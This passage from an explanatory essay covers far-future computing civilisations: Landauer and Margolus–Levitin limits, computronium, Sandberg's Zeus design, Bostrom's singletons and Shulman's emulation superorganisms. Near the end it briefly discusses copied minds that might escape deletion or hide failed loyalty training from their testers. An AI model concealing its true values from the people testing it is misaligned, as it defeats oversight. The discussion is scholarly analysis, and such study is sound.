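# Computronium, singletons and societies of minds: would a computing civilisation value resources differently from a biological one?

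## The claim and the terms it uses

A computing civilisation is one whose members and main activities are computations. Its minds run as software on machines instead of growing in bodies. Nobody has built one, but writers on the far future and on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence discuss it because they suspect that many technological societies end up that way, perhaps running on computronium (matter arranged to compute as much as possible) and perhaps under a singleton (a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level). Several of these writers make some version of the claim that such a civilisation would value physical resources differently from a biological polity such as a human state. They expect it to look for different raw materials, use them at different times and preserve different things.

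The Oort Cloud, a shell of icy bodies around the solar system, is a concrete case. Astronomers infer its existence from the orbits of comets. NASA's *Oort Cloud Facts* places its inner edge between 2,000 and 5,000 astronomical units from the Sun (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun) and its outer edge between 10,000 and 100,000. *Icy Bodies in the New Solar System* (2009) estimates that it holds 10¹¹ to 10¹² comets and, with much less certainty, that their total mass is between a tenth of the Earth's mass and all of it. The cloud is dark, and *A Predicted Dearth of Majority Hypervolatile Ices in Oort Cloud Comets* (2022) puts its temperature at 10 to 20 kelvin. The surrounding interstellar medium sets this temperature because the Sun adds very little heat at that distance.

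A farming society would find useful chemicals there, since water, ammonia and methane stay frozen at such temperatures, but it would lack light and warmth. *Life Among the Comets* (Centauri Dreams, 2013) quotes the aerospace engineer Robert Zubrin, who estimates that gathering one megawatt of sunlight would take a mirror the size of the continental United States. That figure fits the cloud's outer edge. At 2,000 astronomical units, sunlight is 2,500 times stronger, and a mirror about 55 kilometres on a side would be enough. Zubrin thinks fusion is the only workable source either way, and the comets contain deuterium to fuel it. Much of the energy would go to lighting greenhouses and keeping them above freezing.

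A society of software minds would need the fusion reactors too, and the same fuel as the farmers. It would have no greenhouses, though, and unlike the farmers it would benefit from the cold, because the minimum energy a computer needs for certain operations falls with the temperature of its surroundings. Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, repeat an older suggestion that our descendants may prefer the cold outer solar system, particularly if they stop being organic. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar point about space in general in *The Age of Robots* (1993), where he described the vacuum as benign for electronics and lethal for "the wet chemistry of organic life".

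### The argument in five premises

No published work appears to state the whole argument. The version below is a reconstruction from several works, and none of their authors necessarily accepts all of it.

1. Computation needs different physical inputs from living bodies. A body needs food, air, liquid water and a narrow range of temperatures. A computer needs matter to hold its memory, a supply of energy and somewhere to put waste heat.
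2. Minds that can be paused lose little by waiting.
3. Their demand for resources does not run out.
4. A single authority can hold everyone to one policy.
5. A record or a simulation can stand in for the original.

The conclusion is that a computing civilisation under a singleton would have different preferences about resources and what to preserve than a biological polity would.

These premises support different conclusions. The difference in physical inputs is enough to make the two civilisations want different materials and places. A difference in when they use resources requires further premises. Even minds that can sleep through a trillion years gain nothing by waiting for a larger yield if they already have enough, and a plan to wait fails if one impatient faction uses up the store while the others sleep. Whether a civilisation preserves something depends mostly on whether it would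 accept a copy instead. A reader can therefore reject the premise of a single authority, for example, and still expect software minds to settle in cold places.

Some items on the list are also in tension. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, argues that a growing civilisation will need ever more information processing because its parts compete for limited resources and expand to fill their niches, which creates new demand. An effective singleton could stop that process, and endless demand would then have to come from something else, presumably the singleton's own goals.

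The ideas accumulated over about twenty-five years. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagined programs that trade for memory and computing cycles, minds that experience a thousand years in passive storage as no time at all, and later superminds that recreate people of the past in simulation. He pictured many competing entities and no common ruler. Sandberg reviewed the physical limits in 1999, and Ćirković and Bradbury applied the thermodynamics of computing to the geography of the galaxy in 2006. In *Against the Empire*, Ćirković (2008) argued that a civilisation that stops being biological also loses biological motives, such as the drive to fill every niche, and he expected compact, efficient societies instead of expanding ones. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) come closest to a full statement of the claim in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, where they propose that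 advanced civilisations may be aestivating, or lying dormant until the universe is colder. They cover the physics, the pausing of minds, the appetite for resources and the need for coordination, and they treat whole civilisations as singletons. They do not ask whether a record could replace the thing recorded. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) still reviews machine-based civilisations, a turn inward to dense computing, and aestivation as separate models.

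Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, dispute the aestivation paper's thermodynamics and add, "None of this is specific to computation." They point out that any reason to wait applies equally to a civilisation that wants to push matter into galaxy-sized works of art and loses energy to friction along the way. Their remark suggests checking, for every premise, whether a preference comes from being made of software, from having a certain kind of goal or from being governed as a single unit. A biological polity could share the goal or the form of government.

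### Means and ends

Philosophers distinguish valuing something as a means from valuing it as an end, for its own sake. A farmer values sunlight as a means to wheat, and may value her children's happiness as an end. Sandberg and colleagues use this distinction to argue that more resources help with nearly any ultimate goal, though they do not claim to know which goals an advanced civilisation would have. If the goal is happiness, more resources can support more happy minds, and if it is knowledge, they can produce and store more of it. Information processing then serves as a rough measure of how much value a stock of matter and energy could yield. They also note that if some kind of value came directly from energy, without computation, the energy needed to produce it would not depend on temperature and the case for waiting would fail.

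Suppose the farming society and the software society both want, as an end, as many good lives as possible. They will still disagree about the Oort Cloud, because cold helps only the software society. That disagreement is about means, so it isn't evidence about whether software minds have strange values. The premise about records, however, depends on what someone values as an end. If a perfect record replaces a forest, someone who valued the forest for its information loses little, but someone who valued that particular forest as an end has lost it. The physics of computing determines what resources the record needs, but not how someone values the forest.

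### Bits, entropy and the price of erasure

The physical half of the argument depends on a result about erasing information. A bit has two possible states, labelled 0 and 1. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, so nobody can tell its earlier value from the bit alone.

Entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many microscopic arrangements a system could be in, given what an observer knows of it. For W equally likely arrangements, the entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit of unknown value has two possible arrangements, so its entropy is k ln 2. Erasing the bit leaves only one possible arrangement, which reduces its entropy to zero. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the erasure must raise the entropy of something else by at least k ln 2.

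Usually that something is a heat bath, a body so large that it stays at its set temperature however much waste heat a machine releases into it. The night sky can serve as one. A bath at temperature T takes up entropy only together with heat, in the proportion of T joules for each joule per kelvin. Erasing one bit therefore releases at least

E = kT ln 2.

The Landauer limit, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At 10 kelvin, the cold end of the range for the Oort Cloud, it is 9.6 × 10⁻²³ joules, a thirtieth as much. One joule is therefore enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures at 300 kelvin and about 10²² at 10 kelvin.

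A refrigerator on Earth does not provide this gain. An ideal one can hold a computer at 10 kelvin, but for every joule of heat it draws out of the computer, it must release 30 joules into the warm room. The total energy used per bit is then the same as at 300 kelvin. The minimum energy per bit therefore depends on the temperature of the place where the heat ends up, which is why location matters to the argument. A machine that uses power quickly also warms itself above its surroundings, so only a slow one gets the full benefit of a cold site. The calculation concerns machines that already run close to the limit. Sandberg and colleagues assume such machines because they think a million years of engineering ought to be enough to develop them.

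Strictly speaking, energy is the wrong thing to count. Take two tanks of water, one hot and one cold. An engine between them can do work until both are lukewarm, and then it stops, although (apart from the work taken out) all the energy is still in the tanks. Physicists use the term free energy for the part of a system's energy that can still do work. Negentropy is a closely related quantity: how far a system's entropy S lies below S_max, the most that its energy would allow. Bennett and colleagues treat negentropy as the basic currency. A store of it can pay for at most

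(S_max − S) / (k ln 2)

erasures, so one bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory, at any temperature.

This is consistent with the Landauer limit. A charged battery holds energy with almost no entropy. To use that energy for erasures, a civilisation has to put the unwanted entropy into a bath. A cold bath absorbs more entropy per joule than a warm one, so the battery is worth more beside a cold bath. Other stores can absorb the entropy themselves, as the colder of the two tanks can until both reach the same temperature. The temperature of the sky doesn't matter for such a store. Whether a civilisation gains by waiting for the universe to cool therefore depends heavily on which kind of store it has.

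### Why reversible computing does not make computation free

Landauer's limit applies to erasure, and a computer can avoid most erasures. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the gate loses information. If the machine keeps the inputs alongside the output, it loses no information and could run the step backwards. Reversible computing builds whole calculations from such steps, which in principle need not release heat.

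A computer that keeps every intermediate result eventually fills its memory. Charles Bennett, who co-wrote the reply to the aestivation paper, described the remedy in 1973. The computer runs forward and keeps everything, copies out the answer, and then undoes its steps until its working memory is back in its initial state. According to Sandberg and colleagues, this leaves only the energy needed to set the input and write the output.

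Even so, computing still uses energy in several ways. Heat occasionally flips a stored bit, with a probability proportional to e^(−E_b/kT), where E_b is the height of the energy barrier between the bit's two states. A barrier that gives a factor of e⁻²⁰ at 300 kelvin gives e⁻⁶⁰⁰ at 10 kelvin, so heat almost never flips a bit at the lower temperature. Cold surroundings also reduce the energy needed to correct each error. Some errors remain because bits can flip by quantum tunnelling at any temperature. Correcting an error requires erasing the information about what went wrong. A machine can delay that erasure by moving the bad bit into a spare cell, until it runs out of spare cells.

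Preparing N blank bits of new memory also takes at least N times kT ln 2 of energy, on top of the work of building the cells. Sandberg adds perception to the list, because a mind that keeps taking in information about the outside world needs room to store it and must eventually find more memory or clear some.

Then there is friction. Bennett and colleagues note that in the most realistic models of reversible computers, driving the calculation forward at a finite speed creates entropy, and that the amount per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. Slower is cheaper. But errors arrive at a steady rate, so a slower step also collects more of them. If a step lasts a time t, its cost has the form

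a/t + bt,

where a stands for friction and b for the rate at which errors accumulate. The sum is smallest at t = √(a/b), where it equals 2√(ab), which is above zero for any real machine. That is the right speed for a civilisation whose scarce resource is negentropy. One that had plenty of negentropy and too few machines would run them faster and accept the extra waste.

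## Computronium: matter arranged for computing

### Two meanings of the word

In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus, computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Programmable Matter*, a paper about a material made entirely of tiny computers. Each computer would be very simple and would exchange signals only with its immediate neighbours. With the right program, a block of the material could model almost any physical object. Ball (2014), in *programmable matter kicks off*, writes that people often attribute the idea of programmable matter to this paper. Engineers now use the phrase mainly for materials that change shape or other properties on command, which *Programmable matter as a cyber-physical* notes is quite different from what Toffoli meant.

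The material would be a physical version of a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends only on the present states of nearby cells. Margolus (1999) gives an example in *Crystalline Computation*, using a chequerboard where every square holds a 0 or a 1. The white squares and the black squares take turns to update, and a square flips if exactly two of its four neighbours hold a 1. A square's neighbours are all the other colour, so they stay fixed while it updates, and updating the same colour twice in a row restores the grid. The rule therefore loses no information, and a machine running it could in principle avoid the energy loss that comes with erasing information. Other rules that are just as local and not much more complicated can carry out any calculation that an ordinary computer can.

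Margolus favours such grids for physical reasons. No signal travels faster than light, so parts of a calculation that often exchange data should sit close together. In *CAM-8*, Margolus (1993) claims that the laws of physics allow the greatest density of computing only in machines that copy this feature of nature. Identical cells are also easier to design and test, and a builder can enlarge the grid indefinitely by adding more.

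Margolus and Toffoli built a machine along these lines, the CAM-8. *Toffoli vita* (Toffoli 2021) describes it as embodying programmable matter. Margolus reckons it was about a thousand times as cost-effective as a supercomputer for the simulations that suited it. Few researchers adopted it, because most already had access to supercomputers with familiar software and their methods were shifting towards ones that ran better on conventional hardware.

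The word computronium had appeared in a *Science* headline by August 1991. Margolus uses it for a crystal-like array of identical reversible elements, each perhaps the size of a molecule, and he expects a small chunk to outperform all the computers of 1999 combined. Others were already using the word more loosely. On the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed far-future technology, a reader asked Leitl (1998) whether he had coined it for "optimized computational matters", and Leitl replied with the passage from Margolus.

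In this later sense, computronium is whatever arrangement of a given amount of matter makes the best computer, whether or not it is a grid of identical cells. The argument about computing civilisations depends on this sense because it concerns how much computing a stock of matter can yield.

### The physical ceilings

A bit has flipped once its new state is fully distinguishable from its old one, and quantum mechanics limits how soon that can happen. A system with one exact energy never changes in any observable way. A system in an equal combination of two energies does change, and it changes faster the further apart they are. If the lower energy is zero and the average is E, the upper one is 2E, and the system reaches a fully distinguishable state after a time h/4E, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Margolus and the physicist Lev Levitin proved that no system with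 the same average energy can do it sooner. The Margolus–Levitin limit is therefore

4E/h

flips a second. A system that passes through a long series of distinct states, instead of flipping between two, manages at most half that rate.

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) applied this limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". By E = mc², a kilogram has 9 × 10¹⁶ joules of energy, which allows about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The machine's internal design does not affect this figure. For example, spreading the energy over a thousand times as many processors makes each of them a thousand times slower.

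Memory has a ceiling too. Quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from distinguishing infinitely many states in a finite region with finite energy. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein turned this into a bound on the number of bits, I, that fit in a sphere of radius R:

I ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2),

where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a mass M in kilograms and a radius in metres, this comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴³ × MR bits. Sandberg calculates that a single proton could hold 44 bits. A kilogram in a one-litre sphere could hold about 1.6 × 10⁴².

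The Bekenstein bound is a loose upper limit, though. Lloyd made a tighter estimate by treating the kilogram as pure radiation filling the litre and counting the states it could be in. He got about 2.1 × 10³¹ bits, which is lower by a factor of nearly 10¹¹. Black holes are the only known objects that reach the Bekenstein bound.

### Why no buildable material comes close

Tegmark (2015), in *Consciousness as a State of Matter*, puts the best computers of his time about 38 orders of magnitude below the speed limit. He and Lloyd give the same two reasons. Computers use huge numbers of particles to store each bit, and nearly all their energy is in the form of those particles' mass, which does no computing.

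To use all of that energy, a machine would have to turn its own matter into radiation. Lloyd calculates that the radiation in his one-litre computer would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin, and he compares a typical state of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The builder would have to contain this radiation and steer it precisely through each step of a program, and nobody knows how to do either.

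The laptop also has to get rid of the information about its errors, which it can do only by radiating it through its surface. Lloyd finds that the machine overheats if more than about one operation in ten billion goes wrong. Even at that error rate, some 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the Sun's entire output, would have to flow in and out of a one-litre box.

A machine that stays solid has lower limits on speed and memory. Sandberg notes that above about 10¹⁵ changes a second, each change involves more energy than the bonds that hold molecules together, and the material starts to break up. A kilogram of ordinary matter contains roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei. Lloyd estimates that if each one stored a bit and flipped at the maximum rate, the kilogram would perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, roughly 50 billion times fewer than the ultimate laptop. The gap in memory is much smaller, with the laptop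 storing about 2 million times as much. Lloyd expects engineers to approach the limits on memory more easily than those on speed.

Even 10⁴⁰ is hard to reach. Sandberg considers a far sparser device, with 10¹² bits in a cubic centimetre, that erases every bit 10¹⁵ times a second at room temperature. Under the Landauer limit, it must release at least 2.8 million watts from each cubic centimetre, enough to vaporise it. A dense solid computer therefore has to run much more slowly or avoid nearly all erasure. It would also need an enormous number of data channels, which take up matter themselves, because reading 10²³ bits through a single channel at 10¹² bits a second would take about 3,000 years.

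### Best for what?

Lloyd also calculates what would happen if someone crushed the kilogram into a black hole. The results show why calling something "the best computer" requires saying what it is best at.

| One kilogram as | Operations a second | Bits of memory | Time for a signal to cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter in a litre | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds |
| Radiation in a litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.1 × 10³¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ seconds |
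| A black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ seconds |

The black hole and the litre of radiation perform the same number of operations because they have the same energy, but the radiation has over 500 trillion times as much memory. A signal can travel round the black hole from one side to the other in less time than an average bit takes to flip, so the black hole suits a calculation in which every step depends on the one before. In the litre of radiation, a bit could flip about ten billion times while a signal crossed, so the radiation suits work that splits into many separate pieces.

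Heat also limits less exotic machines. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a sphere of quantum-dot logic, a proposed kind of circuit that stores bits in the positions of single electrons. At full speed it releases about 62 kilowatts of heat per cubic metre. If it cools only by radiating from its surface, it will melt if its radius exceeds 470 metres. Running it at 3 per cent of full speed cuts the heat per cubic metre by a factor of a thousand and allows a radius of 470 kilometres.

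The slow sphere has a billion times the volume, so it does about 30 million times as much computing in total. It also gets about 30 times as many operations from each joule, but each kilogram does only 3 per cent as much computing per second. The right speed again depends on whether energy or matter is scarcer.

Computronium is matter arranged to do as much computing as possible per unit of whatever resource is scarce, so civilisations short of different resources would build it differently. The history of CAM-8 fits this definition. It gave more simulation per dollar of hardware, but the researchers it was meant for apparently lacked time to learn a new machine more than they lacked hardware.

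### Delay inside one computer

A signal takes up to 2R/c to cross a sphere of radius R. Jupiter's radius is about 70,000 kilometres, so a message from one side of a Jupiter-sized computer to the other takes 0.47 seconds. A processor running at 1 gigahertz would complete about 470 million cycles before the message arrived. For a signal to cross within a single cycle, the machine could be no more than 30 centimetres wide.

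How much communication delays matter depends on the task. They hardly slow a computer testing a billion unrelated designs, since each region can work alone and send its results at the end. They matter more for a mind that has to act as a whole. Sandberg estimates that a software mind like a human one, running at normal human speed, could spread over at most 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it down. At a thousand times that speed, his estimate falls to 30 kilometres.

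Large minds may still be possible if they have several levels. Human reflexes already work this way. Fast local circuits handle most perception and movement, and slower processes supervise them. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could add more levels and stay unified at the top, where it would think slowly. *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* applies the idea to whole civilisations. To the fastest members, the outside world might seem frozen, while the civilisation as a whole changed at a pace that suited its surroundings.

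### A planet made mostly of cable

Sandberg's "Zeus" is a design for a planet-sized computer that takes these limits into account. It is a sphere of nearly solid diamond-like carbon, 9,000 kilometres in radius and about 1.8 times as massive as the Earth. It could not be much larger, because the pressure inside would crush the diamond's crystal structure at a radius that Sandberg calculates to be about 9,760 kilometres. A separate shield around the sphere keeps out radiation and carries the radiators. Fusion reactors outside the shield supply power.

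The processors and memory sit in small units that Sandberg calls nodes. He assumes they switch once every picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Light covers 0.3 millimetres in that time, so he makes each node 0.3 millimetres wide to keep its parts synchronised. Each node links to about 100 others, and 99 per cent of these links go to nearby nodes.

The remaining 1 per cent of links, the long ones, take up nearly all the volume. Each node has one long link on average, and each link joins two nodes, so there are half as many long links as nodes. A long link is an optical channel about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre wide and, on average, 12,000 kilometres long. The long links therefore take up 6 × 10⁻⁸ cubic metres per node, about 2,200 times the volume of the node itself. Sandberg therefore puts all the nodes in a surface layer 1,350 metres thick, where they can also shed heat easily, and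 fills the interior with links. In a sphere twice as wide, the long links would be twice as long and take up an even larger share of the volume.

A layer of that thickness can hold about 5 × 10²⁸ nodes. (Sandberg's paper gives 5 × 10³⁷, but that many nodes of this size would not fit even if they filled the whole sphere.) If each node performs one operation per picosecond, Zeus performs about 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Sandberg thinks each node would more likely be a cluster of many processors, which would raise the total considerably. A message between two random points on the surface takes about 0.04 seconds, or 40 billion switching times.

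Zeus runs at 4 kelvin, only slightly warmer than the 3-kelvin background of space, so its surface can radiate just 10 billion watts. That limits it to 2.6 × 10³² bit erasures a second, or about 5,000 per node. A node that switches a trillion times a second could therefore erase only one bit every 200 million steps, even if communication used no energy. The design works only if its computing is almost perfectly reversible.

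Sandberg's "Uranos", a swarm of solar collectors and computers around a Sun-like star, is far better for work that involves a lot of erasing. It can erase nearly 10⁴⁶ bits a second. He suggests keeping bodies like Zeus in orbit outside the swarm as archives.

### Related words

A Jupiter brain is a computer the size of a planet, and a Matrioshka brain is a set of nested shells around a star in which each shell runs on the waste heat of the one inside it. Both terms describe structures, whereas computronium is a material they might be built from. A Matrioshka brain could also be made of ordinary silicon chips.

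Tegmark uses "computronium" more broadly than most writers, to mean the most general substance that can process information as a computer. It must be able to run any program, given enough time and memory, but it need not run programs especially well. He contrasts it with perceptronium, his name for the most general substance that feels subjectively self-aware. He conjectures that perceptronium must store and process information and also meet two further conditions. Its information must form a whole that can't be split into nearly independent parts, and forces inside the system must drive most of what happens in it. He leaves open whether a computer meets the first condition. He presents these conditions as necessary for consciousness but doesn't claim that they are sufficient. If he is right, a planet of computronium could do a great deal of computing without any experience.

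Hedonium is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Civilisations with very different goals could all want computronium as a means, but only one that valued pleasure as an end would have a reason to fill its territory with hedonium. The two materials might also differ physically. If pleasure comes from running a particular kind of program, the best hedonium would be hardware specialised for that program, and it might run other programs poorly. If pleasure requires something other than computation, even the fastest possible computer might produce none.

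### A brain, a data centre and a black hole

A human brain is far from the best computer that could be built from its matter. Its neurons fire at most about 100 times a second, while ordinary matter allows changes 10¹³ times faster. Signals do cross the brain in roughly the time a neuron needs between firings, which is good design because it lets the parts stay synchronised. The brain had to grow inside an animal and run on food. Perhaps few computers could do better under those constraints, but a software society would not share them.

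A data centre also fails to qualify as computronium if matter is the scarce resource, because much of it is building, air and cooling equipment, and its chips use far more electrons per bit than physics requires. If money is the scarce resource and the builder can use only present technology, a well-run data centre may be close to the best available. But almost any sensible purchase of computers would then count as computronium, and the word would no longer refer to anything unusual.

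A black hole reaches the physical limits of computing but may still be useless as a computer. In classical physics, nothing that falls in comes out. Quantum theory predicts that black holes evaporate by giving off Hawking radiation, and some work in string theory suggests that this radiation carries information back out in altered form. If so, Lloyd argues, someone could encode a problem in the matter that forms the hole and read the answer from the radiation. A one-kilogram hole would last about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds and perform up to 10³² operations in that time. The lifetime grows with the cube of the mass, so a hole as heavy as the Sun would take vastly longer than the current age of the universe to evaporate. Programming a black hole would also require predicting what it does to its input, which takes a theory of quantum gravity that physicists do not yet have.

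## Singletons and societies of minds

The fourth premise of the argument is that a single authority can hold everyone to one policy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with such an authority a singleton, a term from set theory for a set with only one member. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says the authority can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A civilisation that wanted to leave its fuel unused for a trillion years would need both powers, because it would have to stop impatient members from burning the fuel and settle who holds which region.

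Whether an authority is a singleton depends on who else can reach it. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or aliens could reach the planet. Two civilisations could each be a singleton if they were too far apart ever to affect each other.

### From a world republic to a moral code

A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship could be a singleton. Bostrom's other examples are a friendly superintelligent machine, provided that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans, and an uploaded human mind that makes itself superintelligent and takes over the world. In all these cases it is easy to say who or what the agency is.

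Bostrom's stranger cases include a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it, outsiders do better by joining, as long as the followers can detect and punish cheating. The code could then spread to everyone without any government. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton only if the code is detailed enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour across the whole society, so a code that merely forbade murder would presumably not qualify.

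A singleton could also form because all advanced individuals and cultures come to accept the same values. Bostrom says the values and everyone who holds them together make up an agency, in a broad sense of the word. This case is the hardest to reconcile with the two powers, since agreement alone doesn't give anyone the means to stop a later dissenter. The shared values must also be ones that people can pursue together, such as wanting a forest to survive. Two people who both want to be emperor have the same ambition but will fight over it.

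None of these arrangements requires everyone to think alike. Bostrom (1998) defined a singleton on the Extropians mailing list in September 1998 as a power with no external competition, and noted that it could still choose to have a "tooth-and-claw ecology" inside. Two months later, Bostrom (1998) wrote that a singleton might have one mind or contain many independent ones. He associated the idea with global efficiency but left open what the efficiency was for, with one possible goal being to let humans and their successors pursue their own aims without coercion. The 2005 paper compares the inside of a singleton to a liberal democracy, and suggests that a superintelligent machine could govern so lightly that the inhabitants would hardly notice it.

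Knowing that a civilisation is a singleton is therefore not enough to predict what it will do with its resources. One singleton might save all the negentropy for later, while another might divide it equally and let people use their shares as they liked. According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain from a joint policy but each party has a reason to break it.

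### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks it is more likely true than not. Part of his case is that people have lived in progressively larger units, from bands of hunter-gatherers to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and international institutions now sit above those. He also expects better surveillance, lie detection and artificial intelligence to make central control easier, although widespread cryptography could make it harder. A singleton could form if one group gained a decisive lead in some powerful technology and stopped everyone else from catching up, or if a catastrophe persuaded people to unite, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

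The historical trend is weak evidence. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has 193, largely because empires broke up. Many earlier mergers were also responses to a threat from a rival neighbour, and a society about to unite the whole world would have no such neighbour left.

A better reason comes from Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton, once formed, might use security technology to remain stable for ever. If so, a divided world could unite at any time and would then stay united, so a singleton becomes more likely as time passes. However, people may lose the chance to unite if they spread through space first.

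The alternative is a multipolar scenario, which *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to one of Bostrom's later books, defines as one in which no single agent takes over the world. The guide describes the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that this outcome is more likely. It also notes that predicting a multipolar world requires knowing how the agents interact as well as what their goals are. For instance, every faction might prefer to save fuel but burn it anyway for fear that the others will.

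### Three things called a society of minds

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave the phrase its best-known meaning in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*. He argued that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, and that none of these has a mind of its own. When a child builds a tower of blocks, an agent called Builder relies on other agents to choose a spot, add blocks and decide when to stop. The agent that adds blocks relies on others to find, grasp and move them. The lowest-level agents have no concept of a tower. Agents can also conflict, as when the urge to keep building competes with hunger, and what the child does next depends on which prevails.

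In the political sense, a society of minds is a population of separate thinkers, each with its own memories, aims and welfare. A city is an example. Its members need votes, markets or laws to reach a joint decision because they want different things.

A group of copies that act together falls somewhere between a single mind and a city. Each copy is a complete mind and could live alone, but all of them began as the same person and may still want the same things.

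These differences affect how a society can treat its members. Switching off Builder to free some memory harms nobody except perhaps the child, whereas deleting a citizen is killing. Whether deleting one of a thousand recent copies is also killing depends on what makes someone the same person over time, a question on which the copies may have their own views.

Software could blur all these boundaries. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) imagines uploaded minds that hire outside modules for arithmetic, then for language, and finally for running their own lives. Competition might reward this until the economy consisted of single modules and vast colonies of modules, with nothing resembling a person at any level. He worries that such a society might contain no conscious beings. Bostrom (1997) had earlier asked, in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, how anyone would count superminds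 that can merge and divide at enormous speed. Minds might even unite only temporarily. Sandberg opens *We, Borg* with a passage from Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* in which separate, specialised brains sometimes become mere nodes of a single mind.

### How copies could form a singleton

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, gives the most detailed argument that it would be easier for software minds to unite than for humans. He starts from whole brain emulations, which are software models that behave as a particular human brain would. Nobody has built one yet.

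An operator could save an emulation's state and start any number of copies from it. Human workers are at their best for only part of the day, so the operator would save the emulation when it was rested and alert. A fresh copy would do each short job, and the operator would then delete it and give its computing power to the next copy. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour. For longer work, the operator could let a copy learn the background first and then save it in that state.

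Deletion would also speed up training. An operator could teach a million copies in different ways, keep the best performer as the template for the next round and delete the rest.

All of this works only if the copies cooperate, and a copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape. Shulman calls a group of related emulations a superorganism if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

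Some people might already accept such terms. Shulman cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connection, regardless of the body. A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a teleporter that destroys a traveller's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and slightly fewer accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller dies. Someone who thinks the traveller survives might regard being deleted and replaced by a copy from the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening of heavy drinking. Others might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept the risk of death.

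Competition would then favour the groups that accepted it. If copying drove wages down to the cost of running an emulation, even a modest advantage in productivity would let superorganisms outbid everyone else for hardware. Superorganisms would also weigh losses differently. Shulman imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other by striking first, but only by suffering a retaliation that kills 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, while a superorganism would lose copies that it could soon replace.

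Whether emulations could change politics as well as productivity depends on whether they can be trusted. Before copying a saved emulation, its makers could put it through exhaustive psychological tests, watch it in staged situations and inspect its software as it ran. Every copy would start with the tested motives. Each would work for a short period, and a fresh copy would replace it before its values had time to change. A government could staff its police and civil service with billions of these copies, or even one for each of its other residents.

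Two rival superorganisms could use the same technique to enforce a treaty. Human states often refuse inspections because an inspector may carry military secrets home. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams with copies from each side. All members of a team could see what its sensors recorded, and each would have an independent way to raise the alarm. Their messages to the outside would be public and too short to hide a code. The two sides would regularly reset the inspectors to their saved states, erasing anything they had learned about the other side's defences. If more superorganisms joined such a treaty, they could build a global singleton. Shulman thinks they would have good reason to do so, but would have to do it before they dispersed in space.

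This part of the case for a single authority depends most clearly on being software, since humans could found a world republic but could not restore its officials from backup.

### Whether copies would stay united

Copies begin to diverge as soon as they have different experiences. Shulman raises this problem and proposes deleting the copies, or restoring them to a saved state, before they diverge far. Restored copies forget whatever they learned since the save. An inspector restored every evening cannot pursue a long investigation unless someone saves a newer version. Its makers would have to test that version again, because it may have acquired new loyalties along with its knowledge. A civilisation meant to last for a trillion years would need to learn, so it would have to replace its templates occasionally, and the copies could disagree about when to replace them and what the new ones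 should be.

Copies with a shared origin may also have conflicting interests, even before any drift. Suppose two identical copies both want to survive and there is hardware for only one. Each wants its own survival, so their interests conflict even though they are identical. Shulman replies that a person who cares equally about her future copies would, before making them, want them to care equally about one another, because that serves her wishes best. She could therefore train them to do so, but a copy in which the training failed would have a strong reason to hide it. The scheme therefore depends on tests that reveal how an emulation will act when it faces deletion, and nobody knows how reliable such tests could be.

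Identical copies also share their weaknesses, so an argument or malicious code that corrupts one official will probably corrupt them all. Teams drawn from several lineages reduce this danger, but only to the extent that the lineages differ.

### The argument on the Extropians list

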